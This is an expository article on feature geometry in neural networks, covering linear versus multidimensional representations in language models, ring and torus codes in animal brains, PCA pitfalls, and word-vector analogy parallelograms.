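# Feature geometry beyond linear directions in neural representations

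## What it means for a feature to be a direction, a plane or a curve

Feature geometry is the study of the shapes that concepts take inside artificial neural networks. A network turns each input, such as a sentence or a picture, into long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Inputs with something in common tend to have related positions. For years most researchers pictured each concept as a single direction in this space, and many concepts fit that picture well. Others, such as the days of the week or the position of a word in a line of text, lie on rings and curves. Since 2024 researchers have done much work to find such shapes and study what they do. Feature geometry is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts.

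### Seven weekdays as seven points

A language model that reads "The meeting is on Monday" first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a vector, which is a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, a stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at every token position, called the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, it has 768 entries. If we put each of the seven days in the sentence and record the activation at the last word, at the same layer each time, we get seven points in 768 dimensions.

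The day of the week is a feature, which means it is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers compute Monday's centroid by averaging the activations over many sentences that mention Monday. They do this to remove the influence of the rest of each sentence.

Researchers can't plot 768 dimensions directly, so they usually start with principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Plotting the points along two or three of these directions often reveals a shape. Probing starts with known labels, such as the day each sentence mentions. The researcher fits a simple function, usually a linear one, that predicts the day from the activation. A linear function multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds the results, which amounts to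 measuring how far the point lies along one direction.

PCA and probes analyze activations without changing them, while patching and steering change an activation as the network runs. In patching, a researcher might give a model the prompt "Two days from Monday is", replace part of its activation at "Monday" with the matching part from a run on "Tuesday", and check whether the answer changes from Wednesday to Thursday. Linear steering moves the activation along a straight line, for example by adding Tuesday's centroid minus Monday's.

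### One direction for each feature

The straight-line picture has a name, the linear representation hypothesis, and it contains two claims. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, separate them: every representation in a language model lies along a one-dimensional line, and the model's state is a sparse sum of those representations. "Sparse" means that only a few of the many possible features are active at once. In symbols, an activation x is

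x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

where each v is a fixed direction, each f is a single number giving the strength of one feature on this input, and most of the f's are zero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) has the same idea in compact form, x = Az, with the directions as columns of the matrix A and the strengths, none of them negative, in the list z.

The sum can have far more terms than the space has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 directions at exact right angles to each other, but vastly more at nearly right angles. Elhage and colleagues, whose *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) made the hypothesis popular, proposed that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent extra features and tolerate some interference between them, which is called superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features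 can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear function has to be able to recover each one.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo the packing. It learns a large dictionary of vectors, called atoms, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. This design assumes the linear representation hypothesis, as does much other work. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They found that much of this work uses the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it.

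Two simple ways of representing the days of the week with linear directions both fail to capture the weekly cycle. One gives each day its own direction, at right angles to the others, which doesn't show that Tuesday follows Monday. The other uses a single "day number" direction, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7. This keeps the order but puts Sunday as far from Monday as possible, even though Monday comes next.

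### A plane for the week

Engels and colleagues kept the sum and dropped the lines. In their multidimensional superposition hypothesis an activation is

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

where each f is now a short list of numbers and each V is a matrix that places the list in the big space. The columns of V span a small flat subspace, and the subspaces of different features stand at nearly right angles to one another, as the directions did before.

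Two numbers are enough to represent the days of the week. If Monday is k = 0, Tuesday is k = 1 and so on, f can be the pair (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). This places the seven days at the corners of a regular heptagon, with Sunday next to Monday. Moving two days ahead is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, whatever the starting day. Projecting onto a single direction loses this cyclic structure. Along the direction that points at Monday, for example, Monday has the value 1, Tuesday and Sunday both have 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. Another direction may break the ties, but it still puts the days on a line, where they no longer form a cycle.

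The cosine and sine parts of Vf are not separate features in any useful sense, because the cosine determines the sine up to its sign and the days activate both together. Splitting the plane into these two directions is still algebraically valid, and treating each as a feature would return us to the original hypothesis. Engels and colleagues therefore count a feature as multidimensional only if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. By that standard, the latitude and longitude of a place might be two ordinary features, even though they form a map together. The multidimensional hypothesis is in this respect stricter than the original, because it requires the terms of the sum to be independent.

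### Flat rings, winding curves and unreadable codes

People have called all sorts of things "nonlinear", and it helps to keep three cases apart.

A ring in a flat plane is the mildest departure from a linear direction. Linear functions can read off the cosine and sine, and they can also pick out single days. On the direction that points at Monday, every other day scores at most about 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 finds only Monday. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) uses this fact to defend the older view. It argues that although the days together may form a manifold (a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface), each day is a linearly separable point on it.

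Some curves bend through more than two dimensions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, tracks the number of characters since the last line break. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and in the first three the points formed something like a helix. Yet a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. A probe can succeed without capturing the winding, just as height alone is enough to tell how far up a spiral staircase someone is. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve winds because one dimension is too few to keep 150 values distinguishable and 150 dimensions would be wasteful.

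So a good linear probe does not establish that a feature lies on a line, or even that the feature exists as a unit. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, describes a toy network whose features are pairs of colour and shape. A linear probe would find "red" in this network, though the network has no "red" feature.

Codes that no linear function can read are much rarer. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found one in very small networks, which mark a token's place in a sequence by the size of its vector instead of its direction. A failed probe is weak evidence of such a code, because the researcher may have probed for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues give the example of OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. When Nanda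 and colleagues probed it, linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

### The quarrel over the word "linear"

Engels and colleagues released a paper in May 2024 originally titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the people behind the 2022 formulation, responded that July in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that the paper had shown him that the older definition conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He thought the second idea was much deeper, because most interpretability work could continue with small changes if some features turned out to need a plane, but it would be "back to the drawing board" if features did not add.

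Olah's revised definition requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector change only its intensity. A ring can meet both conditions. Lengthening the vector for Monday only makes it represent Monday more strongly, so each point on the ring lies on a ray from the origin, and the ray's angle determines which day it represents. The weekday activations in GPT-2 look roughly like this. Engels and colleagues found that the largest principal component of these activations tracked intensity, and they describe the whole structure as closer to a cone than a circle.

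The definition also sensibly excludes the size-based code that Csordás and colleagues found, which breaks the scaling rule because a longer vector means a different position in the sequence. Olah predicted that a network might bend a curve through extra dimensions, because neighbouring points on the curve are nearly parallel vectors and so are hard to tell apart. The character counts later confirmed this. Anyone who sees a clean shape in the first few principal components and discards the rest as noise may therefore be discarding part of the representation.

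Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction and added "One-Dimensionally" to the title. In a footnote to the revised paper, they explain that their features are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. So the two sides no longer disagreed about the facts of the weekday features.

Researchers still use "linear" in different senses. The interpretability company Goodfire uses it narrowly, for a direction whose length gives the intensity, but its *The World Inside Neural Networks* grants that other principled definitions allow curves. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes storing features linearly from reading them linearly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations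 count as the same. Lee and colleagues make the most practical proposal, that a claim of linearity should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data, because the answer can change with each of them. Without those details, the claim that language models represent things linearly is too vague to test.

### What there is to find out about a shape

To check whether a model represents the weekdays as a ring, researchers can apply PCA to the weekday centroids or search through a sparse autoencoder's atoms. The same methods work on brain recordings. Probes need more care because seven centroids in a space of hundreds of dimensions will almost always be in general position, so some linear map sends them exactly onto a heptagon in any order, even a scrambled one. A circular probe is therefore weak evidence unless it works on fresh data or has little freedom to begin with. Engels and colleagues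 confined theirs to the top five principal components to avoid overfitting. Word statistics and mathematical derivations can predict a ring and explain why one would form, but confirming that it exists requires examining the model's activations.

The days of the week can form a ring without any continuous quantity behind it, so it matters whether the points between the days mean anything. Olah gave the example of "midnight on Tuesday": if its activation falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found that in ordinary text the days bunched at the corners with nothing in between, although phrases such as "very late on Monday" did shift the activation in Mistral 7B, an open language model, towards the following day. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to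 compress lists of which words occur in a passage, with each month as a separate yes-or-no feature. The months still formed a ring, because January appears near February and December more often than near August. In such a network, a point halfway between January and February does not represent a date.

Prieto and colleagues call this presence-coding and contrast it with value-coding, in which a network stores a quantity, such as an angle or a coordinate, because its task requires one. A PCA plot of the ring can look the same in both cases. Researchers can distinguish them by testing inputs with intermediate values, by studying small networks whose task they designed, or by placing the activation in a gap and recording the output.

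Finding a shape in the activations does not show that the network computes with it. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates the formation of a representation with its use. Probes and PCA provide evidence only of formation. Testing for use requires patching, steering or removing the subspace, and the geometry gives a prediction to test. Monday and Thursday are three steps apart on the ring of weekdays, and the midpoint of the straight line between them lies near the centre, at 22% of the radius, where there is no day. Steering along the ring should instead pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. Goodfire ran a test of this kind on a network that predicts the next image of a car rolling in a valley, in which activations for the car's position lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the predicted car rolled smoothly over the hills. When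 they moved it in a straight line, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another spot.

Goodfire points out that this match between a model's internal shape and its behaviour need not have occurred. Sometimes there is no sign of it. GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a ring, but when Engels and colleagues asked it to add days to a weekday, it got 8 of 49 problems right, about what guessing would give.

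## Rings and other shapes in recordings from brains

Neuroscientists were looking for rings in brains well before anyone looked for them in language models. In the 1990s, theorists proposed that the possible activity patterns of the cells that track which way an animal faces should form a ring. Recordings of many neurons at once showed such a ring about two decades later.

### Tuning curves and population codes

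When researchers could record only a few neurons at a time, they described each one by its tuning curve, which is its average firing rate as a function of some variable. To measure a tuning curve for head direction, a researcher might split the circle into 30 bins of 12 degrees, count the neuron's spikes (electrical pulses) in each bin, and divide each count by the time the animal spent facing that way. A head-direction cell has a bell-shaped curve, firing fastest when the animal faces one particular direction and more slowly as the head turns to either side.

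Place cells, in a brain region called the hippocampus, each fire when the animal is in a certain part of its surroundings and are mostly quiet elsewhere. Together, their preferred locations cover the animal's surroundings. The "place" can also be abstract. The Simons Foundation (2019) describes hippocampal recordings by Low and colleagues from rodents that either foraged in a two-dimensional space or manipulated a sound along a one-dimensional range of frequencies. In work on language models, Gurnee and colleagues liken some character-count features to place cells, and researchers plot tuning curves for the atoms of sparse autoencoders.

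A single bell-shaped curve can't identify the head angle, because it has the same height on both sides of its peak. The brain gets around this with a population code, in which the joint activity of many neurons represents the value. The firing rates of N neurons at one moment are a point in N-dimensional space. If fᵢ(θ) is the tuning curve of neuron i, the average position of that point at head angle θ is

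(f₁(θ), f₂(θ), …, f_N(θ)).

As the head turns through a full circle, the point travels around a closed loop, which is defined by all the tuning curves together. If the tuning curves are narrow, distant angles activate different cells, and the loop bends through many dimensions instead of lying in a plane, much like the curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is why PCA often failed to show a ring in the mouse recordings described next.

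### A ring in the mouse

Two teams found the loop in mice in 2019 without using the animals' behaviour to look for it. They analysed published recordings from the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus, a small region deep in the brain with many head-direction cells. One team had data from seven mice that foraged in an open arena and slept before or after. The sessions good enough to decode contained only 9 to 50 neurons each.

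This team identified the shape using persistent homology, a method from topology (the study of properties that survive stretching and bending). The method places a ball around every data point and grows all the balls at the same rate. If the points form a ring, neighbouring balls soon merge into a band with a hole in the middle, which fills in much later. Noise also produces holes, but they close quickly, so a hole that lasts over a wide range of radii is probably a real feature of the data. The mouse recordings had one such hole, and *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, the other team's paper, likewise reports a one-dimensional structure with one connected piece and one hole.

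The first team then fitted a closed curve through the points and measured each point's position along it. Apart from an arbitrary starting point and direction, this position closely matched the mouse's head angle, and equal turns of the head corresponded to equal distances along the curve. In one mouse, position on the curve accounted for about 94% of the covariance between neurons, while the head angle measured by tracking lights accounted for about 75%. Position on the curve may reflect the animal's own sense of direction, which is sometimes wrong, more closely than the measured head angle does.

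Persistent homology needs this kind of follow-up because it captures little of the geometry. It can't distinguish a flat sheet from a solid ball, since neither has a hole, and a few stray points can make its results misleading.

### Why sleep and darkness matter

We can learn little about how the neurons work from a ring recorded in an awake animal. Even if the neurons had no connections to each other and each received a signal about head angle from elsewhere, their activity would still trace a ring, because head angles go around in a circle.

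Theorists proposed the ring attractor, a network whose own connections keep its activity on a ring of stable states. Neurons with similar preferred directions excite each other and inhibit the rest, so one "bump" of activity persists without input. Signals about turning move the bump around the ring, and activity pushed off the ring returns to it.

Recordings during sleep separate the two explanations, because the animal no longer gets a head angle from the outside world. During REM sleep, the stage with the most dreaming, the mouse activity stayed on almost the same ring as during waking and moved around it without settling at particular angles. Activity that left the ring tended to return. This is much stronger evidence for an attractor than a plot of waking data, although it doesn't show whether the thalamus produces the ring alone or together with other regions. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory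 tuning equivalence in a cortical network* describes the same kind of ring in the postsubiculum, a cortical area, during both waking and REM sleep.

In non-REM sleep the ring widened into a cone. The angle around the cone still corresponded to head direction, and the distance from the tip corresponded to the overall firing rate. The weekdays in GPT-2 have a similar arrangement, in which the angle corresponds to the day and the distance corresponds to intensity.

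In the fruit fly, the ring is visible under a microscope because the compass neurons (E-PG neurons) send their branches into a ring-shaped structure in order of heading. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) held flies in place in a virtual-reality arena and imaged these neurons as the flies flapped their wings. A single bump of activity about 90 degrees wide followed the fly's heading. The bump persisted in darkness but no longer followed the fly's turns.

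Kim and colleagues then used a laser to activate neurons at another position on the ring, and a new bump formed there as the old one faded. When they switched the laser off, the new bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly to neighbouring positions. They would have expected bumps to vanish at times and jump to distant positions if the circuit only selected the most active site. The gradual drift fits a ring attractor in which neurons excite their neighbours and inhibit the rest of the ring.

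The fly evidence is also stronger because researchers know more about the wiring. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, the fly's circuit has the connections that a ring attractor needs, while nobody has yet been able to measure the corresponding connections in mammals. However, a 2026 review, *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, notes that the bump may jump or become unstable when visual cues conflict with the fly's own movement.

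### The torus of grid cells

Each grid cell, in the medial entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, fires at many places, which form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Cells with the same spacing and orientation belong to one module. If a rat walks one grid spacing along either of two grid axes 60 degrees apart, the whole module returns to its starting activity. The activity therefore wraps around in two directions, as in a video game where a character who leaves the right edge of the screen reappears on the left and one who leaves the top reappears at the bottom. Joining the opposite edges of the screen gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

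Showing that activity forms a torus takes many more cells than showing that it forms a ring. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats and identified six modules with 66 to 189 grid cells each. They reduced each module's activity to six principal components and applied the growing-balls method. A torus has one connected piece, two separate loops and one enclosed cavity, and the activity of all six modules had exactly these features while the rats foraged in a square arena. As a control, Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's spikes randomly in time and repeated the analysis 1,000 times, and never got holes that lasted as long as those in the real data.

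The torus doesn't simply copy the shape of the room, which had a square floor. It also persisted in a different arena. On a wheel-shaped track that distorted the hexagonal firing patterns, cells stayed near their old positions on the torus. They shifted by an average of 31.5 degrees, compared with 135.8 degrees when Gardner and colleagues shuffled the cells' identities.

The torus appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The module that showed no torus in either stage had only 72 cells, which may be too few. The other module without a torus in slow-wave sleep did show one when the researchers restricted the analysis to 69 cells that fire in bursts. They chose this restriction after seeing the first result, which weakens the evidence, but bursting cells also had the clearest tuning to the torus in every other module.

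The persistence of the torus matters because grid cells could in principle get their pattern from outside the module, in a feedforward network without an attractor. The correlations among place cells change between environments and during sleep, so a torus that depended on them should change too. Gardner and colleagues conclude that connections within the grid-cell system keep the torus rigid, though they don't rule out feedforward contributions.

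Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that brain rhythms play a key role in whether the torus appears. Moving spikes by about 100 milliseconds had little effect on the torus or the hexagonal maps, but larger shifts did affect the torus. Hexagonal tuning curves may therefore not be enough for the method to detect a torus.

### How many objects a population can separate

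Head-direction cells have to preserve differences along a manifold, but recognizing an object requires ignoring them. A dog seen from many angles and distances produces many activity patterns, which together form the dog's manifold. The brain has to distinguish all of these patterns from the ones a cat produces. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) calculated how many such manifolds a linear readout can separate.

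Suppose N neurons respond to P objects, and we assign each object at random to one of two groups. We want a hyperplane (a flat boundary in N dimensions) that separates the manifolds of one group from those of the other. When N is large, such a hyperplane almost always exists if P/N is below a threshold called the manifold capacity, and almost never exists if P/N is above it.

If every object is a single point, the capacity is 2. At the other extreme, each manifold fills an endless flat space of D dimensions. The readout's weight vector must then be at right angles to all D directions of every manifold, which uses up PD of the N dimensions. In the remaining N − PD dimensions the objects are just points, so the threshold is at P = 2(N − PD), or

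P/N = 2/(1 + 2D).

With 1,000 neurons, a linear readout can classify about 2,000 points, 400 infinite planes or 95 infinite ten-dimensional spaces. The number of finite-sized manifolds it can classify falls between these extremes.

For these manifolds, Chung and colleagues introduced anchor points, the points on a manifold that determine where the best boundary goes. A manifold's anchor point moves as the other manifolds change orientation, and the spread of its positions gives an effective radius and dimension. A ball with the same radius and dimension has roughly the same capacity as the original shape. Capacity drops once the radius passes a value proportional to 1/√D, so a manifold with four times the dimension needs half the radius to stay equally separable. The theory assumes that manifolds are randomly oriented, which may not be true of real ones. Under that assumption, *Simplified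 derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024) confirmed the capacity with a more complete calculation.

Researchers can apply the same measures to artificial networks. Chou, Le and colleagues used manifold geometry to follow networks during training in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*. As the networks learned features, the task-relevant manifolds became easier to separate, and the changes in their geometry revealed distinct stages of learning.

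Capacity does not help find rings. A hyperplane that has a whole ring on one side also has the disc enclosed by the ring on that side, so the ring and the filled disc have the same capacity. We can use capacity to test whether a network separates weekdays from months, but not whether the weekdays form a cycle.

### Shapes that come from the experiment or the method

Some shapes are low-dimensional because the experiment was simple. Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli have argued that the task limits how many dimensions researchers can observe. Suppose an animal runs along a two-metre track and its neural activity changes little over 20 centimetres. The activity then passes through only about ten clearly different states, so the recording can't show many more than ten dimensions, even with thousands of neurons. Dyer and Kording (*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, 2023) add that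 neuroscientists often choose simple tasks to get simple activity.

This objection does not apply to the mouse ring, because the ring has only one dimension, whereas the foraging mice's location, direction and speed varied in at least five. It does not apply to the torus either, because *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* found it in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed, where the activity had more dimensions than the task.

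PCA can also produce shapes by itself. In 2023 Maxwell Shinn showed that it finds oscillations in data that contain none, provided the data change smoothly over time or space. A random walk, which takes each step in a random direction, is a good example. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives its position along the kth principal component at step t of n as

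√(2λₖ/n) cos(πkt/n),

where λₖ is the variance term for that component. The first component goes through half a cosine cycle, the second through a full cycle and the third through one and a half. Since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, a plot of the first two components is a neat parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. The fraction of variance explained is no protection either, because the first two components of a long walk capture about three quarters of it.

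This mistake is just as easy to make with artificial networks. The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* warns about plots that follow an activation from layer to layer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so even unrelated updates can trace an elegant curve. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) raises the same concern about plots of a network during training, and treats the turning points in its own plots as meaningful only because they match changes in the network's error on unfamiliar data.

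*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) lists the typical signs of a false oscillation: each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. It argues that its network, trained on nuclear physics data, learned real structure, partly because the representations of proton numbers split into even and odd. Smoothness can't explain that split, which places neighbouring numbers far apart.

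### From neurons to activations

Artificial networks are much easier to record from than brains. The mouse ring came from recordings of a few dozen of the several thousand cells in a brain region, whereas a researcher can read all 768 entries of a GPT-2 activation without noise and rerun the same sentence.

Some variables provide less data for detecting a ring than others. A mouse's head passes through every angle, which fills in the ring and provides plenty of points for topological analysis. The days of the week give only seven centroids, which span at most six dimensions in any network, and a hole in the middle of seven points is poor evidence of a continuous circle.

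The attractor theory doesn't carry over directly to transformers. An activation passes through a fixed stack of layers, so it has no time to settle onto a ring as the bump of activity in a fly's brain does. Transformers also have no obvious equivalent of sleep. Networks that feed their state back into themselves can have attractors in the original sense. In a transformer, researchers can still move an activation off the ring and check whether later layers bring it back.

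They can also test whether the ring affects the output, which the fly experiment did not establish. When Kim and colleagues replaced the fly's bump with an artificial one, the circuit represented the new heading, but the fly's behaviour did not change significantly.

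## Word vectors and the parallelogram of analogies

Word embeddings give each word in the vocabulary one fixed vector, so they are simpler than brain recordings, which change whenever the animal moves, or transformer activations, which change with the sentence. By 2013 researchers had found parallelograms in these embeddings, in which the same step leads from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen". This finding was a forerunner of the linear representation hypothesis, because such a step is a direction.

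### From animal names to word2vec

The idea is older than the embeddings. In 1973 the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that concepts are points in a mental space and that the relation between two concepts is the vector from one to the other. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, describe how they tested this with multidimensional scaling, a method that arranges items so that similar ones lie close together. To answer "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", one takes the step from rat to pig and starts it at goat. In general, the answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" should lie near

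B − A + C,

which is the fourth corner of a parallelogram.

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the methods now known as word2vec. The better-known one, skip-gram, learns word vectors by predicting the words around each word in a large body of text. It isn't trained on analogies, but its vectors can be used to solve many of them.

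To measure this, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 questions in 14 categories, such as capital cities, currencies, plurals and past tenses. An answer is correct only if the expected word is the closest one in the vocabulary to B − A + C, so a synonym counts as a mistake. Skip-gram answered 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions correctly. An older recurrent network trained on the same text got 9% and 36%. Guessing would almost never succeed with a vocabulary of 82,000 words. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) points out that recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear, also improve at the task with more data, so the pattern isn't just a result of skip-gram's simple design.

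### An example with four words

Suppose that embeddings had only two coordinates, the first for gender and the second for royalty, with these invented values:

man = (1, 1), woman = (2, 1), king = (1, 5), queen = (2, 5).

To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", we compute woman − man + king = (2 − 1 + 1, 1 − 1 + 5) = (2, 5), which is exactly the vector for queen.

Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates, and many of them have nothing to do with the analogy. "Queen" is also a rock band, for example, so we can add a third coordinate for pop music that is 2 for queen and 0 for the other words. The sum is now (2, 5, 0), which is 2 units from queen but only 1 unit from king. The standard test measures closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths, but king is still closer by that measure. The test returns queen only because Mikolov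 and colleagues, like most later researchers, excluded the three words in the question from the possible answers.

### What the benchmark measured

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the analogy test on skip-gram vectors without the exclusion rule. The closest word was the third word of the question (king, in the example) 93% of the time and the second word (woman) 5% of the time.

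Linzen acknowledges that a person would also rule out the question words. But if B − A + C lies close to C, the method may find the right answer only because that answer is C's nearest neighbour. Linzen tested this by ignoring A and B and returning the word closest to C. This got 70% of the plurals right, since "bananas" is close to "banana" regardless of the offset. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it got 45% right. Over the whole test, the full method scored 60%, and returning C's nearest neighbour scored about 24%. The offset helped in every category, but it accounts for much less of the method's accuracy than the total score suggests.

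Accuracy fell from 69% to 17% when Linzen asked for a city given its state instead of a state given its city. If the offsets are consistent, reversing the questions should make no difference, because subtracting the offset leads back to the starting word. But two cities in the same state can't form a parallelogram with it. If the same offset led from both Chicago and Springfield to Illinois, the two cities would have to be the same point.

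Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that two more accurate methods for solving analogies also depend on how similar the words are. They argued against using offsets either as a benchmark or as a model of how word vectors encode relations. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, measured offsets more directly. They reported that the offsets of pairs with the same relation are usually closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but are better aligned than those of mismatched pairs. Real embeddings therefore do contain parallelograms, but heavily distorted ones.

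The total score also depends on which relations the test includes. More than a quarter of the questions in the 2013 test are about capital cities, one of the easiest categories. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, got 95.4% right for the capitals of well-known countries, 50% for turning adjectives into adverbs and 9.2% for currencies. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a balanced test, BATS, that covers inflection, word formation, dictionary relations and encyclopedic facts. ACL's *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*, a page of BATS results, notes that methods using a whole set of example pairs do considerably better than those using a single pair. It recommends using the task to describe an embedding instead of grading it.

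### Human analogies and the inside of language models

Psychologists used the new embeddings to test Rumelhart and Abrahamson's theory of human reasoning. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared offsets with people's judgements of how similar two relations are. The offsets matched those judgements better for some relations than for others, and some of the mismatch came from geometric constraints that apply to any vector space.

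In 2020 the same three researchers studied people's answers to 846 analogy questions. The parallelogram predicted the most popular answers fairly well, but similarity to the third word better predicted the full range of answers. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using GloVe, an embedding built from counts of which words occur near each other. They ranked 2.2 million words by each rule, and the top 0.1% included 78% of human answers under the parallelogram rule and 84% under the similarity rule.

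Liu and colleagues suspected that the theory might be right about good analogies even if people often produce bad ones. They gave the 846 questions to six large language models and asked people to rate both the models' answers and human answers on a seven-point scale. The raters slightly preferred the models' answers, by at most 0.18 points on average. This advantage disappeared in a comparison of only the most common answers, so it came mostly from people's less common, weaker answers. Answers that better fitted the parallelogram in GloVe got higher ratings, but answers closer to the third word did not. The effect of fit was small. Its correlation with rating was 0.19, which accounts for about 4% of the variation.

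They also looked for parallelograms inside four of the models. They recorded the residual stream for each word at every fourth layer and measured how nearly parallel the two offsets were. In Gemma-3-27B, this measure predicted the ratings about half as well as GloVe did, and in the other three models about a fifth as well. Recording the words inside the full analogy instead of alone made the predictions worse. A model can therefore complete analogies well without clear parallelograms among its representations of the four words.

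This doesn't rule out vector arithmetic in language models, because Liu and colleagues tested whether parallel offsets predict human ratings, not whether changing a model's activations would change its answers. A model might also represent the relation separately from the words. In 2023, two groups gave language models prompts with a few examples of a task and extracted "function vectors" from the activations. These are single vectors that carry information about the task.

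### Co-occurrence and the PMI table

Why should predicting nearby words produce parallelograms at all? Most explanations start from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would suggest:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

Here p(x) is the probability of word x, and p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together within a short window of text. If two words each have a probability of one in 1,000, they would occur together by chance one time in a million. If they occur together eight times in a million, their PMI is log 8, or about 2.1.

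In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that skip-gram in effect compresses a table with a row and a column for every word, where each cell holds the PMI of the row's word and the column's word. Skip-gram learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. At the training optimum, the dot product of x's word vector and y's neighbour vector equals PMI(x, y) minus a constant.

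The designers of GloVe had conjectured that an analogy holds when, for every word w,

p(w | king) / p(w | queen) ≈ p(w | man) / p(w | woman).

"Beard", for instance, should be more common near "king" than near "queen" by the same factor as it is more common near "man" than near "woman". "Crown" should be equally common near both words in each pair. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences between PMI values, so the condition becomes that king − queen equals man − woman in every column of the table. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, when skip-gram vectors reproduce the table exactly, this condition is equivalent to the four word vectors forming a parallelogram.

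Their main theorem uses the lengths of the parallelogram's sides. Under further assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors decreases linearly as PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) increases. Opposite sides of a parallelogram are equally long, so this quantity must be the same for man–woman and king–queen, and for man–king and woman–queen. The four words must also lie in one plane. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the predicted relation with distance held only moderately, with a correlation of 0.5. But analogies were easier to solve when this quantity was more uniform across a relation's word pairs. It varied most for currencies, the worst category, perhaps because a country and its currency typically occurred together only 19 times.

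One of these assumptions is that a word's two vectors are the same apart from a common scale. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, point out that PMI tables from real text don't allow the two sets of vectors to be equal, and rescaling doesn't remove the problem. They offered an explanation based on paraphrase. Two pairs of words paraphrase each other if the same words tend to appear around them. If {king, woman} paraphrases {man, queen}, then

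queen = king − man + woman + error,

where the error depends on how good the paraphrase is and on how strongly the words within each pair attract or avoid each other.

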